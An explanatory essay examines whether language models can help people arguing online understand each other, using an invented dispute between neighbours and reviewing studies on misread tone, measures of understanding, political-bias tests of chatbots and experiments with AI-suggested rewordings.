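# Can language models help two people in a heated online argument understand each other?

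## What understanding an opponent means and how it is measured

A language model is an AI system, such as the one behind a chatbot, that is trained on text and can write or rewrite it on request. Researchers have recently used these models to try to help people who disagree understand each other better, including people who argue in writing. A model can soften a message before it is sent, tell each side what the other means, join a chat as a mediator (a third party that helps two sides talk without deciding the matter for them), or draft a text that both sides could sign. Whether this improves understanding depends a good deal on what "understanding" means, because experiments measure several different things and call them all understanding. Few experiments have put two angry people and a language model in the same conversation, so most of the evidence comes from calmer or more artificial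 settings.

### How a written argument goes wrong

In an invented example, two neighbours, Anna and Ben, are arguing in an online group about closing their street to cars. Anna writes, "We should close the street to cars. The kids could play outside again." Ben replies, "Fine. And how does my mother get to the clinic?" Anna responds, "So your parking space matters more than children's safety." Ben answers, "I never mentioned parking. Typical."

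Ben meant his "fine" literally. He was open to the idea and had a practical question about his mother, who cannot walk far. Anna took the "fine" as sarcasm and the question as a no, then assumed his motive was parking, though he had never said so. By the fourth message Ben was angry too, and nobody had said anything about the clinic.

If Ben had said "fine" across a garden fence, his voice would probably have made his meaning clear. Kruger and colleagues concluded from five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) that people overestimate how well they communicate by e-mail. They attributed this overconfidence to the difficulty of seeing beyond one's own perspective, because writers "hear" the tone they intend and assume that readers will too. In three studies described in the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*, Riordan and Trichtinger found that readers were poor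 at judging the tone of e-mails from both friends and strangers.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Kumar and Jaidka (2026) measured how much written cues help readers recognise emotion. They showed 513 X users short posts whose writers had labelled their own emotion. Some posts kept their emoji, capitals, stretched spellings and expressive punctuation, and others had them removed. With the cues, readers named the right emotion in 1.32 more posts out of eight when the posts were literal, and in 0.92 more when they were sarcastic. Sarcasm cut the odds of a correct reading by about 70 per cent, more than the cues could make up for. In focus groups with 25 other users, people who were unsure about a post tended to read it more negatively than its writer had labelled it. Anna did roughly the same with "fine", although the posts in the study were not addressed to the people reading them.

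*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023) measured perceptions of anger in a similar way. The researchers messaged Twitter users within 15 minutes of a political tweet and asked how outraged they had felt while writing it. Other people, both Democrats and Republicans, then read the tweets without the writers' names and rated the writers' outrage on the same 7-point scale. In three studies, readers' ratings were 0.59, 0.58 and 0.62 points higher than the writers' own. Their ratings of the writers' happiness did not reliably differ from the writers' own. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in those three studies, corrected the error, and reproduced the effects.

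An error of six tenths of a point is modest for any one tweet, and it may not be entirely the reader's fault. Brady and colleagues point out that platforms reward outrage, so some authors may express more of it than they feel. A reader could then judge the tweet correctly and still overestimate the author's outrage. But the errors run in one direction, and they add up. Participants who saw a feed of tweets whose outrage readers had heavily overestimated judged the whole network to be more outraged, which is one source of the false beliefs people hold about what their opponents think.

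Besides losing tone, text can make a disagreement too plain. Roos, Koudenburg and Postmes (2020), in *Online Social Regulation*, had 32 groups of three Dutch students discuss controversial topics both in a text chat and face to face. Each discussion included a planted fourth member who voiced a right-wing opinion among mostly left-wing students. Face to face, people hedge, hum, nod and trail off. In the chat they responded to each other less and stated their views more bluntly, and they came away feeling ignored, more polarized and less of a group. Roos and colleagues put this down to misattribution, with people blaming their partners for effects of the medium. So a chat message can be blunt about the writer's position and still leave their feelings unclear, as a bare "And how does my mother get to the clinic?" does.

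Restoring the missing signals by technical means has proved hard. *Attempts to encourage diplomacy in online interactions* describes a keyboard for interjecting small sounds and a chat that showed each person's typing live, and its title calls the attempts informative failures. It would be simpler for people to talk. In *Speaking Makes Disagreement More Constructive Than Writing*, Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans ran randomized experiments with 1,576 people who disagreed with their partners, and those who spoke reported more understanding and less conflict than those who wrote. Yet 84 per cent of people in a further study said they would rather write when they expected to disagree. If people keep choosing to write even though speaking works better, it is worth helping them understand each other in writing.

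### What a language model does with such an exchange

A language model receives the four messages as one stretch of text, along with an instruction, such as to say what Ben means in words he would accept. It produces an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it according to patterns from its training. It might write, "Ben may be open to closing the street. He is asking how his mother would get to the clinic." This restatement rests on a charitable reading, which takes a message in the most reasonable sense its words allow. But the model has only the same words that misled Anna. If Ben had really been sarcastic, the restatement would have attributed to him a concession he never made. It is a guess until Ben confirms it, and it is useful largely because he can confirm or correct it before the next insult. Forum moderators do similar work. Heitmayer (2026),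 drawing on interviews with 32 Reddit moderators, describes good online dialogue as repairing breaches of the norms as they happen, since breaches are routine even in discussions that end well.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose the restatement goes out and the thread calms down. At least four different things may have happened.

Ben may report that Anna heard and understood him, which is *felt understanding*. Anna may have gained *accurate understanding*, so that she can state or predict what Ben thinks, checked against what Ben himself says. They may show *less hostility* in their words or in how they regard each other. In political studies this often means less partisan animosity, which is dislike of people on the other side rather than disagreement with their policies. Or they may be in more *agreement*, with their opinions about the street closer than before.

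Better understanding, less conflict and closer attitudes often occur together, which is why studies treat them as one. In experiments by Bevis and colleagues, speech had all three effects. The researchers measured understanding mainly by asking participants two questions about how well each partner had understood the other's position. Only one of their studies also checked how accurately people could predict their partner's stance.

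Feeling understood is a poor measure of being understood accurately. In *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening*, Ren and Schaumberg (2024) ran 11 studies with 3,396 adults. They held the listener's behaviour constant or controlled it, and revealed whether the listener agreed only after the conversation. Speakers rated listeners who disagreed with them as worse listeners. They seem to have reasoned that their view was correct, so anyone who still disagreed had not paid attention. Anna could therefore understand Ben's position perfectly, vote against him, and leave him sure that she had never listened. She could also say she agrees and leave him feeling understood, even if she knows nothing about the clinic.

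*Listening Across the Divide* (Saluk, Itzchakov and colleagues, 2026) reports more hopeful results. Over five studies with 1,624 people, speakers who experienced attentive, non-judgmental listening reported greater well-being even in a disagreement. In two of the studies, speakers benefited more from good listening by someone who disagreed than from middling listening by someone who agreed. So people can feel heard without agreement if the listener is skilled, though this may be partly because they overestimate how much the listener agrees. According to The Psychologist, disagreeing listeners were rated well in only one study by Ren and Schaumberg, in which they showed respect and interest and explained in general terms why they disagreed, and speakers took this as a sign of partial agreement. A language model that adds appreciation to every reply could cause the same mistake on a large scale.

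*Listen for a change?*, a field experiment by Santoro and colleagues, tested whether listening to people makes it easier to persuade them. Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* reports that listening can improve the connection between two people but may add little to persuasion. This is good news for anyone who wants a tool that helps people understand each other without steering them.

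Hostility can fall without any gain in understanding. Ben can simply leave the group. Bevis and colleagues remark that avoiding a conversation minimizes conflict but teaches nobody anything. Hostility can also fall while opinions move further apart, as the title of *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) states. That paper scores the text itself. Its toxicity score is based on the share of human raters who would call a comment toxic, and its hostility score on how close the comment's words are in meaning to the word "hate". Such scores take little effort to compute and can cover millions of comments, but an icily polite message can easily score low on both. Accurate understanding doesn't guarantee less hostility, either. If Ben's real worry were his parking space, an accurate restatement of it would confirm Anna's worst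 suspicion.

Agreement, finally, can come from fatigue. Ben writes "OK, close it" to end the thread, and Anna still believes it was about parking.

### Putting a number on accurate understanding

Of the four outcomes, accurate understanding is the one that needs both people's answers. Ben privately rates a few statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Anna guesses his ratings, once after the fourth message and once after she has read a restatement that Ben has approved. The error on each statement is the distance between guess and answer, whichever is larger:

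error = |Anna's guess − Ben's answer|

| Statement | Ben's answer | Anna's guess before | Error before | Anna's guess after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could support closing the street to cars." | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| "Parking is my main concern." | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | | | 3.5 | | 1.0 |

Anna's average error has dropped by 2.5 points. She need not have changed her own mind about the street, or like Ben any better.

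Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, used this measure on 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements on a 7-point scale. Without preparation, the predictors were off by 1.46 points on average. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's perspective did worse, with an average error of 1.71. Asking their partner about the statements for five minutes instead reduced the error to 0.88. When couples could discuss only half the statements, predictions improved only for that half.

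If this carries over to quarrelling neighbours, who know and like each other less than couples do, urging Anna to imagine herself in Ben's place may achieve nothing. A restatement would help to the extent that it gives her information from Ben, and only on the points it covers. The couples were also poor judges of their own accuracy. Their confidence barely differed between the groups, and on average they thought they had got nearly 14 of the 20 answers exactly right when they had got about six. Anna could be just as wrong about how well she understands Ben, so her understanding has to be checked directly.

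This measure can mislead in several ways. Someone who answers 4 to everything is never off by more than 3. If researchers pick only topics on which the two sides are known to clash, a person can score well by guessing the opposite of their own view, and Eyal and colleagues warn that such gains are easily mistaken for insight. Ben's answers can also change. If Anna's third message annoys him so much that his support for the closure drops from 5 to 2, her original guess of 2 becomes exactly right even though she has learned nothing. A careful study therefore asks Ben for his view both times and compares Anna with people who got no restatement. Even then, the score covers only Ben's position and not his reasons. An ideological Turing test, in which Anna tries to state his view so well that people who share it take her for one of their own, comes closer to checking whether she understands those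 reasons.

### Where a model can step in

A model can intervene in the neighbours' argument at five points, and the choice of point affects which of the four outcomes the model might change.

- **Before sending.** The model suggests a new wording to the writer. Ben's question might become "I'm open to this, but how would my mother get to the clinic?" *PersonaMail* (2026) applies the idea to the tone of difficult e-mails. Bevis and colleagues give a reason to expect something from it: language that signals openness to the other view predicted a constructive disagreement more strongly in writing than in speech, and people used less of it in writing. A rewording that only adds politeness, however, may lower hostility and tell Anna nothing new.
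- **On reading.** The model offers Anna a charitable reading of Ben's message before she replies. Ben may never see it, so a wrong reading can go uncorrected.
- **As a third party.** The model joins the conversation as a mediator, asks Ben what he meant, and restates each side to the other. Here it can collect new information, which is what lowered the error among the couples.
- **As a drafter of joint text.** The model writes a group statement, a short text that members of a divided group can jointly endorse: close the street in the afternoons, say, and let cars through for residents who cannot walk far. Signatures under it show agreement with the text. They do not show that Anna could explain why the exception is there.
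- **In ranking.** The model, or a simpler algorithm, orders the posts in the group so that those which win approval from people who usually disagree rise to the top. This is bridging-based ranking. It leaves Anna's and Ben's messages as they wrote them and changes which ones the rest of the street sees first.

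## Tests of whether models state each side fairly

A model has to put Ben's view into words to reword his message, explain it to Anna or draft a text that both could sign. If it does this well for Anna's side and badly for Ben's, it could make the quarrel worse while appearing to help. Researchers and AI companies test this skill in several ways. Most of their tests concern American politics, and none of those below has a model help two people who are arguing with each other.

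### The ideological Turing test

In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine without seeing either, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted the idea to politics in a post on Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had said in an interview that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, doubted this and proposed a test. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. To pass, a person must state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". A perfect imitator would get about one vote in six, the same as chance.

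The judges need to hold the view being imitated. One reader commented under Caplan's post that a liberal posing as a conservative would probably fool other liberals more easily than he would fool conservatives. The judges also need to not know who is posing. Ilya Somin published an imitation of liberal arguments, and more readers thought it failed than succeeded. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he said this was partly because his readers already knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard.

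To run the test on a model, a researcher would collect short statements from people who hold a view, have the model write more of the same length, shuffle them, and ask other people who hold the view to pick out the model's. The researcher would need to disguise the model's style somewhat, or judges could identify its statements by the prose rather than by how they present the view. An easier version, which needs no disguise, asks people who hold the view whether they would put their name to the model's statement. This is closer to what matters in a quarrel, where Ben can know that a model wrote the restatement as long as he accepts it.

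### Two company tests

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to pass the ideological Turing test, meaning that they should be able to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. The evaluation on the same page is narrower. Testers send a model two requests on the same contested topic from opposite political perspectives, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The evaluation uses 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories.

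Another model then grades the answers. It scores even-handedness by comparing the two answers in a pair on depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so a pair with three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. It also records whether an answer acknowledges opposing arguments and whether the tested model refused the request.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). Anthropic treats the top four as roughly level. The conditions were not quite equal, because the Claude models ran with their usual system prompt, standing instructions that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can change scores noticeably.

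Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives results without those instructions. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent, up from 94.9 for the earlier Mythos 5, and refused 2.1 per cent of requests, down from 5.1. The improvement came from requests for humorous stories that argue a position and requests to convince the user of one. Scores this close to 100 leave little room for the test to distinguish between good models.

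Not all of its measures apply to a quarrel. In the 2025 results, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing arguments in 46 per cent of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent and Grok 4 in 34 per cent. Acknowledging them may be good when someone asks a chatbot about policy, but it would be a fault when restating one person's view. If Anna reads that Ben is worried about his mother, "although most residents could manage without a car", the model has added a rebuttal to a view it was supposed to state.

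The choice of grader matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded every model's answers, including its own. When GPT-5 graded with the same instructions, the two agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. Models therefore apply the scoring rule more consistently than people do, but consistent graders can still make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models differed when GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed although one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The equivalent for Ben would be a courteous restatement that leaves out the clinic.

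OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes a comparable evaluation in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It comes closer to a heated argument because it varies how angry the question is. It uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. One neutral question is about the role the US border with Mexico plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version begins, "Our country is being invaded". A version of GPT-5 scores each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

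OpenAI found little or no bias in its models' answers to neutral or slightly slanted questions, and moderate bias in their answers to emotionally charged ones. Among strongly charged questions, liberal ones produced more bias than conservative ones. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers in everyday use show signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because few everyday questions are politically slanted.

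In a quarrel, the fault to watch for is amplification, where a model echoes the user's slant and strengthens it. If Anna pastes the thread into a chatbot and adds, "He only cares about his parking, doesn't he?", a model that echoes her will make Ben seem worse than he is. OpenAI's questions each come from a single user, so they can't show how a model responds to angry messages from two people with opposing views.

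### What readers of both parties see

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, Justin Grimmer and Sean Westwood, who study politics at Stanford and Dartmouth. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. Raters compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports 180,126 evaluations in all.

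On 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a slant in models from seven of the eight companies. When asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it because it gives people no second chance. The answer, which raters saw as left-leaning, did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

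Most models did well on Anthropic's test and poorly on this one, but the two tests did not use all the same models, and their tasks also differed. Many of Anthropic's requests told the model which side to argue, while Hall and colleagues asked an open question and left the model to decide what to include. A model can argue either side well on request and still favour one when nobody specifies a side. Both situations arise in the neighbours' group, where "say what Ben means" specifies whose view to state, while "summarise this thread" leaves the model to decide what the main point is.

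The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. Raters saw less slant in the new answers, judged them to be of higher quality and trusted them more. The drop in perceived slant was largest among Republicans. On the death penalty, a Google model's neutral answer included strong arguments from both sides and a statement that there was no widespread consensus. Neutral answers also contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Such words make an answer sound fair whether or not its arguments are, so the drop in perceived slant is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea", since users can see an answer as neutral when it is factually wrong, or as slanted when it is correct.

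Ratings of particular companies can change quickly. In the original study, OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok came out furthest left in a later run, which covered major models released by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that raters had scored as unslanted. Hall also says that models' gradings of political slant often diverge from people's, and argues that companies should not grade their own models. Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, which competes with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the objection holds regardless of who makes it, because people who think a model's description of them is slanted will not be reassured by another model's approval. Hall also notes recent research suggesting that what models write can shift people's views on policy, so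 slant can influence readers as well as annoy them.

### Short answers lose balance

A restatement in a chat has to be short, and brevity can greatly affect how fairly it states each side. In 2026 the Washington Post asked several chatbots contested political questions and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers. But the Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level.

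A LessWrong post, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, reports a rerun of the experiment with these constraints removed step by step. In the last step, the author also dropped questions based on a fringe position, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
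| All instructions, as the Post reported | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Models did the scoring in the rerun, though they agreed with the Post's own labels in 178 of 180 cases. An answer can mention both sides without giving them equal weight, and the rerun still found some slant under a stricter rule based on whether an answer favoured one side's arguments. Under that rule, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's.

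The 19-word restatement of Ben in the previous section covers only him, so it doesn't need to leave room for Anna's arguments. But a model that has to summarize a whole thread in two sentences must leave something out, and these results suggest that its omissions will not be random.

### Views outside the usual camps

Most of these tests assume two sides. Ben is on neither side of the argument about his own street, because he would accept the closure if his mother could still get to the clinic. A model can only state a position like his if it can express more than the two or three most common views.

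Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, measured how wide a range of views models produce when nobody assigns them one. The study took 12 topics from citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents discuss a policy question, and had groups of five models answer the surveys that the human participants had answered. There were 1,980 runs. In two-thirds of them the models also discussed the topic before answering a second time. Flechtner calculated the spread of views in each group from the distance between every two members' answers:

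spread = average of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ over all pairs of members

Here xᵢ is the list of member i's answers, put on a common scale, and a spread of zero means everyone answered identically. Before discussion, the average spread was 18.8 for the human groups and about 6.5 for the model groups.

The study's design accounts for some of that gap. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with identical instructions, and Flechtner turned off the randomness that normally makes a model's answers vary. Groups that mixed models from different companies are a fairer comparison, and they reached about 9.5, half the human figure.

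In the discussions, the models rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually elaborating different parts of a shared position. This was not apparent from the tone of the discussions. On a scale from 0 to 4 for qualities such as respect and giving reasons, the models averaged 2.94 and people in a European deliberation averaged 2.98.

Models can express a wider range of views if someone supplies them. In a smaller pilot, Flechtner gave each model a description of a viewpoint based on real participants' survey answers, and the spread rose to 27.7, well above the human figure. Some overshoot was likely, because each description stressed the opinions on which a cluster of participants differed most from the average, and every group got one of each description. The narrow range is therefore mainly a risk when a message leaves part of the writer's view unstated.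 For example, "And how does my mother get to the clinic?" leaves unclear whether Ben supports the closure. A model can leave his position open, but if it fills it in, it will probably choose the one that people who raise such questions usually hold.

Flechtner ran a small test of restatement while preparing the pilot. One model received the five opinions that set a cluster of participants apart and wrote six to eight sentences expressing that viewpoint. A second model saw only this text and had to pick out the five opinions from the full survey list. Flechtner accepted the text if the second model recovered at least three of the five and got the direction of at least three right. All 15 viewpoints eventually passed, after an average of about six attempts each. Newer models might need fewer attempts, and some of the failures may have been due to errors by the second model. But even an accepted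 text could fail to convey two of the five opinions, and a model checked it rather than the people who held the viewpoint.

Models also have trouble recognising views far from the centre. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models placed articles on the political spectrum. They correctly identified 19.2 per cent of the far-left articles and 2.0 per cent of the far-right ones, and often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. Labelling an article is a different task from restating it, but a model that mistakes an extreme position for a moderate one may well restate it as moderate. These figures suggest it would do so more often with far-right positions.

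It also isn't obvious how a summary can fairly represent groups of unequal size. Suppose 20 residents comment on the closure. Eleven are for it, eight are against, and Ben is for it on one condition. If a five-sentence summary gives each position space in proportion to its support, Ben gets 5 per cent of it, or a quarter of a sentence, and in practice his position will be left out. If it gives each position equal space, Ben gets a third of the text, which makes his view look much more common than it is. A model could also count him among the opponents, which would keep the total at 20 but omit his actual position. A tester has to choose a standard before scoring a summary. For settling a dispute, it probably makes sense to keep every distinct position and say how many people hold it, because Ben's condition is the one most likely to lead to a compromise.

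### A paired test on the neighbours' exchange

The company tests could be adapted to check a model on Anna and Ben's exchange. A tester writes a mirror image of the exchange, in which the street is already closed and Anna wants to reopen it, and keeps Ben's reply as similar as possible. The tester then gives the model the same instruction for both versions, which is to say what Ben means in words he would accept. The restatements below are invented.

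| | Original | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's proposal | "We should close the street to cars." | "We should open the street to cars." |
| Ben's reply | "Fine. And how does my mother get to the clinic?" | "Fine. And where do the kids play?" |
| Model's restatement | "Ben may be open to closing the street. He is asking how his mother would get to the clinic." | "Ben objects to opening the street. He is worried that the children would have nowhere to play." |

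Both restatements are polite, are about the same length and mention Ben's concern, so a grader looking for similar depth and engagement might well pass the pair. But the model interpreted the same "fine" as willingness in one case and refusal in the other, and both readings favour a street without cars. One pair proves little, because a model's answers vary from run to run, but the same pattern across many runs and many differently worded pairs would be slant.

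The paired test can detect bias towards one side, but not a mistake that the model makes on both. For example, a model that interprets "fine" as willingness both times passes the test, even if Ben was being sarcastic and both interpretations are wrong.

The ideological Turing test has a similar limit. A good model's best case against closing a street might start with parking and go on to deliveries, emergency vehicles and residents who cannot walk far. Many opponents of street closures would endorse that case, so the model would pass. But the same case would hurt Ben, who isn't an opponent. Anna has just accused him of being motivated by parking, and a case that begins with parking would confirm her mistake about him.

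A tester could measure this gap by having the model write two texts. The first would be based on the topic alone and state what a resident with doubts about the closure typically thinks. The second would be based on Ben's messages. Ben would see both without labels, choose the one closer to what he meant, and mark anything missing or added. If people in his position chose the second text no more often than the first, the model would be telling Anna what such people usually think, which she already believes she knows.

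## Suggested rewordings before a message is sent

Anna and Ben's quarrel began with one ambiguous word, and only Ben knew what he meant by it. If a model had suggested a clearer wording while he was still writing, he could have accepted, changed or rejected it before Anna saw anything. If the model had guessed wrong, he would have lost a few seconds. Two experiments have tested such help in political discussions. In one, the model reworded messages people had already drafted, and in the other it wrote whole messages for them to send.

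### Three ways to reword a message

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from October 2022 in which 1,574 people in the United States discussed gun laws online, each with someone who disagreed with them. People who wanted stricter laws talked to people who thought the laws were about right or too strict, so some pairs disagreed much more than others. In about two-thirds of the pairs, chosen at random, one partner received suggested rewordings from GPT-3, a language model much weaker than today's. The other partner got no suggestions and saw only the messages the first chose to send.

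The suggestions used three techniques from research on listening and conflict. *Restating* repeats the other person's main point to show that the writer understood it. *Validating* acknowledges that the other person may legitimately hold a different view, without agreeing with it. *Being polite* softens the wording without changing the message. An illustration in Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* shows someone about to tell an opponent of gun control, "You are incredibly naive." The model suggests three other openings: "I understand that you value guns", "I appreciate that you want to protect democracy" and "I think maybe you haven't considered this".

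The techniques would affect a misunderstanding differently. These invented suggestions are for Anna's message, "So your parking space matters more than children's safety."

| Technique | What Anna might send instead |
|---|---|
| Restating | "You're asking how your mother would get to the clinic if we closed the street." |
| Validating | "I can see you have your reasons. For me it's about children's safety." |
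| Being polite | "Could it be that parking matters more to you here than children's safety?" |

Only the restatement deals with what went wrong. It mentions the clinic, and Ben can confirm it. The polite version keeps the accusation that he cares about parking, and the validating one leaves out his reasons. Of the rewordings that users accepted in the experiment, 40 per cent were polite versions, 30 per cent were restatements and 30 per cent were validations.

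The tool intercepted the user's first message of more than four words and then a message in every other turn, regardless of how heated the chat was. Each time, it showed one suggestion of each type in random order. The user could send a suggestion, edit it, or keep the original message.

Argyle and colleagues report that users accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggested rewordings, or about two-thirds. (Some press accounts give 2,742 as the number accepted.) Both totals may be too high, possibly because the paper counted everything twice. Its analysis of tone covers "all 899" messages that users replaced, exactly half of 1,798, and the group sizes in its results imply that users saw about 1,300 prompts, close to half of 2,742. Double counting would leave the acceptance rate at about two-thirds.

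The rewordings changed the tone. A text-analysis program found more hedging, agreement, acknowledgement and positive emotion in them than in the drafts they replaced. The mix of topics, such as background checks or school safety, stayed the same. But comparing topics can't rule out that some rewordings weakened what people had meant to say, because two messages on the same topic can state different positions, such as "Ban these guns" and "I wonder whether we should limit these guns."

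### Better conversations, mainly for the partner

After the chat, participants answered five questions about its quality, including how much they "felt heard and understood" by their partner. Another four questions measured democratic reciprocity, the willingness to give political opponents the same hearing and respect one wants for oneself. One was whether they respected the opinions of people who disagreed with them on gun regulation.

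Partners of people who had seen at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in comparable chats without AI, and scored about 2.5 points higher on reciprocity. In chats long enough for four suggestions, the gain in reciprocity was roughly 6 points. According to Argyle and colleagues, these effects are similar in size to those of programmes that people run without AI. Even the chats without AI went fairly well, with average quality ratings of around three-quarters of the maximum or higher.

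The people who received the suggestions did not report better conversations, which is unsurprising because their partners had no help in making them feel understood. But their reciprocity rose to nearly the same level as their partners'. The experiment can't show why. Choosing between respectful sentences several times may have made them more respectful, or their partners may have answered more kindly.

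Participants' views on gun policy moved slightly on average, and no further in chats with AI suggestions than in chats without them. The benefits seemed largest in pairs that disagreed most at the start, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the main results. When the researchers followed up nearly three months later, they found no sign that any effects had lasted.

The gains in conversation quality were all in how understood people felt. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) credits the experiment with improving "mutual understanding", but nobody asked the participants to predict or state what their partners thought. They might not have been able to. A person who restates an opponent's point unaided has to read it and work out what it is, but when GPT-3 writes the restatement, the user only has to click. Anna could send Ben a good sentence about the clinic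 while still believing that he cares only about parking, and Ben would feel understood even though she hadn't understood him. Or the suggestion might be what first made her notice his point about the clinic. The guessing test that Eyal and colleagues used with couples could tell these cases apart.

The participants were also strangers with no prior quarrel. Christopher Bail, one of the researchers, told Duke Today that the tool was meant to set a conversation on a better course, not to "pull people back from the brink" once they were arguing. In the neighbours' thread, that would mean helping with Ben's first reply, before he had any reason to be angry. By the fourth message, he might well ignore a suggestion to validate Anna's view.

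### Why the larger gain is less certain

The researchers intended each chat to last until the user had received four suggestions, or until the equivalent point in a chat without AI. Only 698 participants, or 44 per cent, were in chats that lasted that long. The 6-point gain comes from comparing only those chats, with and without AI.

That comparison is fair only if the suggestions did not affect who stayed. Suppose the interruptions annoyed impatient users into leaving when they would have stayed in a chat without AI. The treated chats that lasted would then contain a larger share of patient people, whose partners would probably have had a better conversation even without any rewording. Argyle and colleagues report several checks that support their assumption. Completion rates were also reassuringly similar, at 44 per cent of participants in untreated chats and 45 per cent in treated ones,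 although the people who stayed could still have differed between the two groups.

Even if the suggestions had no effect on who stayed, the rise from 2.5 to 6 points doesn't show that three more suggestions caused the extra gain. People who stay in a long chat about guns with an opponent may respond more strongly to respectful treatment than people who leave early. Those who stayed might have gained 6 points from a single suggestion. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some users one suggestion and others four, and compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who left early.

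The paper also compares everyone who entered a chat, which avoids the bias of comparing only those who stayed. This comparison probably understates the suggestions' effect, because it includes people whose chats ended before any suggestion appeared.

### Suggestions for one person or for the whole group

Participants in the gun-policy experiment could not choose whom they talked to, but in an ordinary online group, Ben could leave and find people who agree with him. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) gave people that choice in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*. Their main experiment had 557 participants in the United States, in 60 sessions. Participants in each session discussed whichever of seven political topics divided them most evenly. In each of four rounds, they chatted in groups of three or four for three minutes and could then stay, join another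 group or start a new one.

A third of the sessions had no AI. In the others, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested a new message each time someone in the group posted, and participants could send, edit or ignore it. This goes further than rewording, because participants could send a message without drafting anything.

The researchers compared two kinds of suggestion. For *individual assistance*, they gave the model the participant's stance and told it to reinforce that stance, "even if it is divisive". For *relational assistance*, they also gave it the other members' stances and told it to keep to the participant's viewpoint while acknowledging others' points, finding common ground or using a cooperative tone. One individual suggestion for an opponent of stricter immigration rules read that "fear-driven narratives only distract" from practical solutions. A relational suggestion for the same person,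 in a group that disagreed, called children's safety "key" and added that supporting migrants could enrich the community. The two kinds of suggestion were much more alike among like-minded people.

To see whether like-minded people were clustering together, the researchers calculated the correlation between the stances of people in the same group:

clustering = average of (xᵢ − m)(xⱼ − m) over all pairs in the same group ÷ variance of the stances

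Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the stances of two people who share a group, and m is the average stance. People with more groupmates count more towards the average and the variance. Suppose two people have a stance of +2 and two have a stance of −2, so the average is 0 and the variance is 4. If they form two like-minded pairs, each product is 4 and clustering is 1. If each pair has one person from each side, each product is −4 and clustering is −1.

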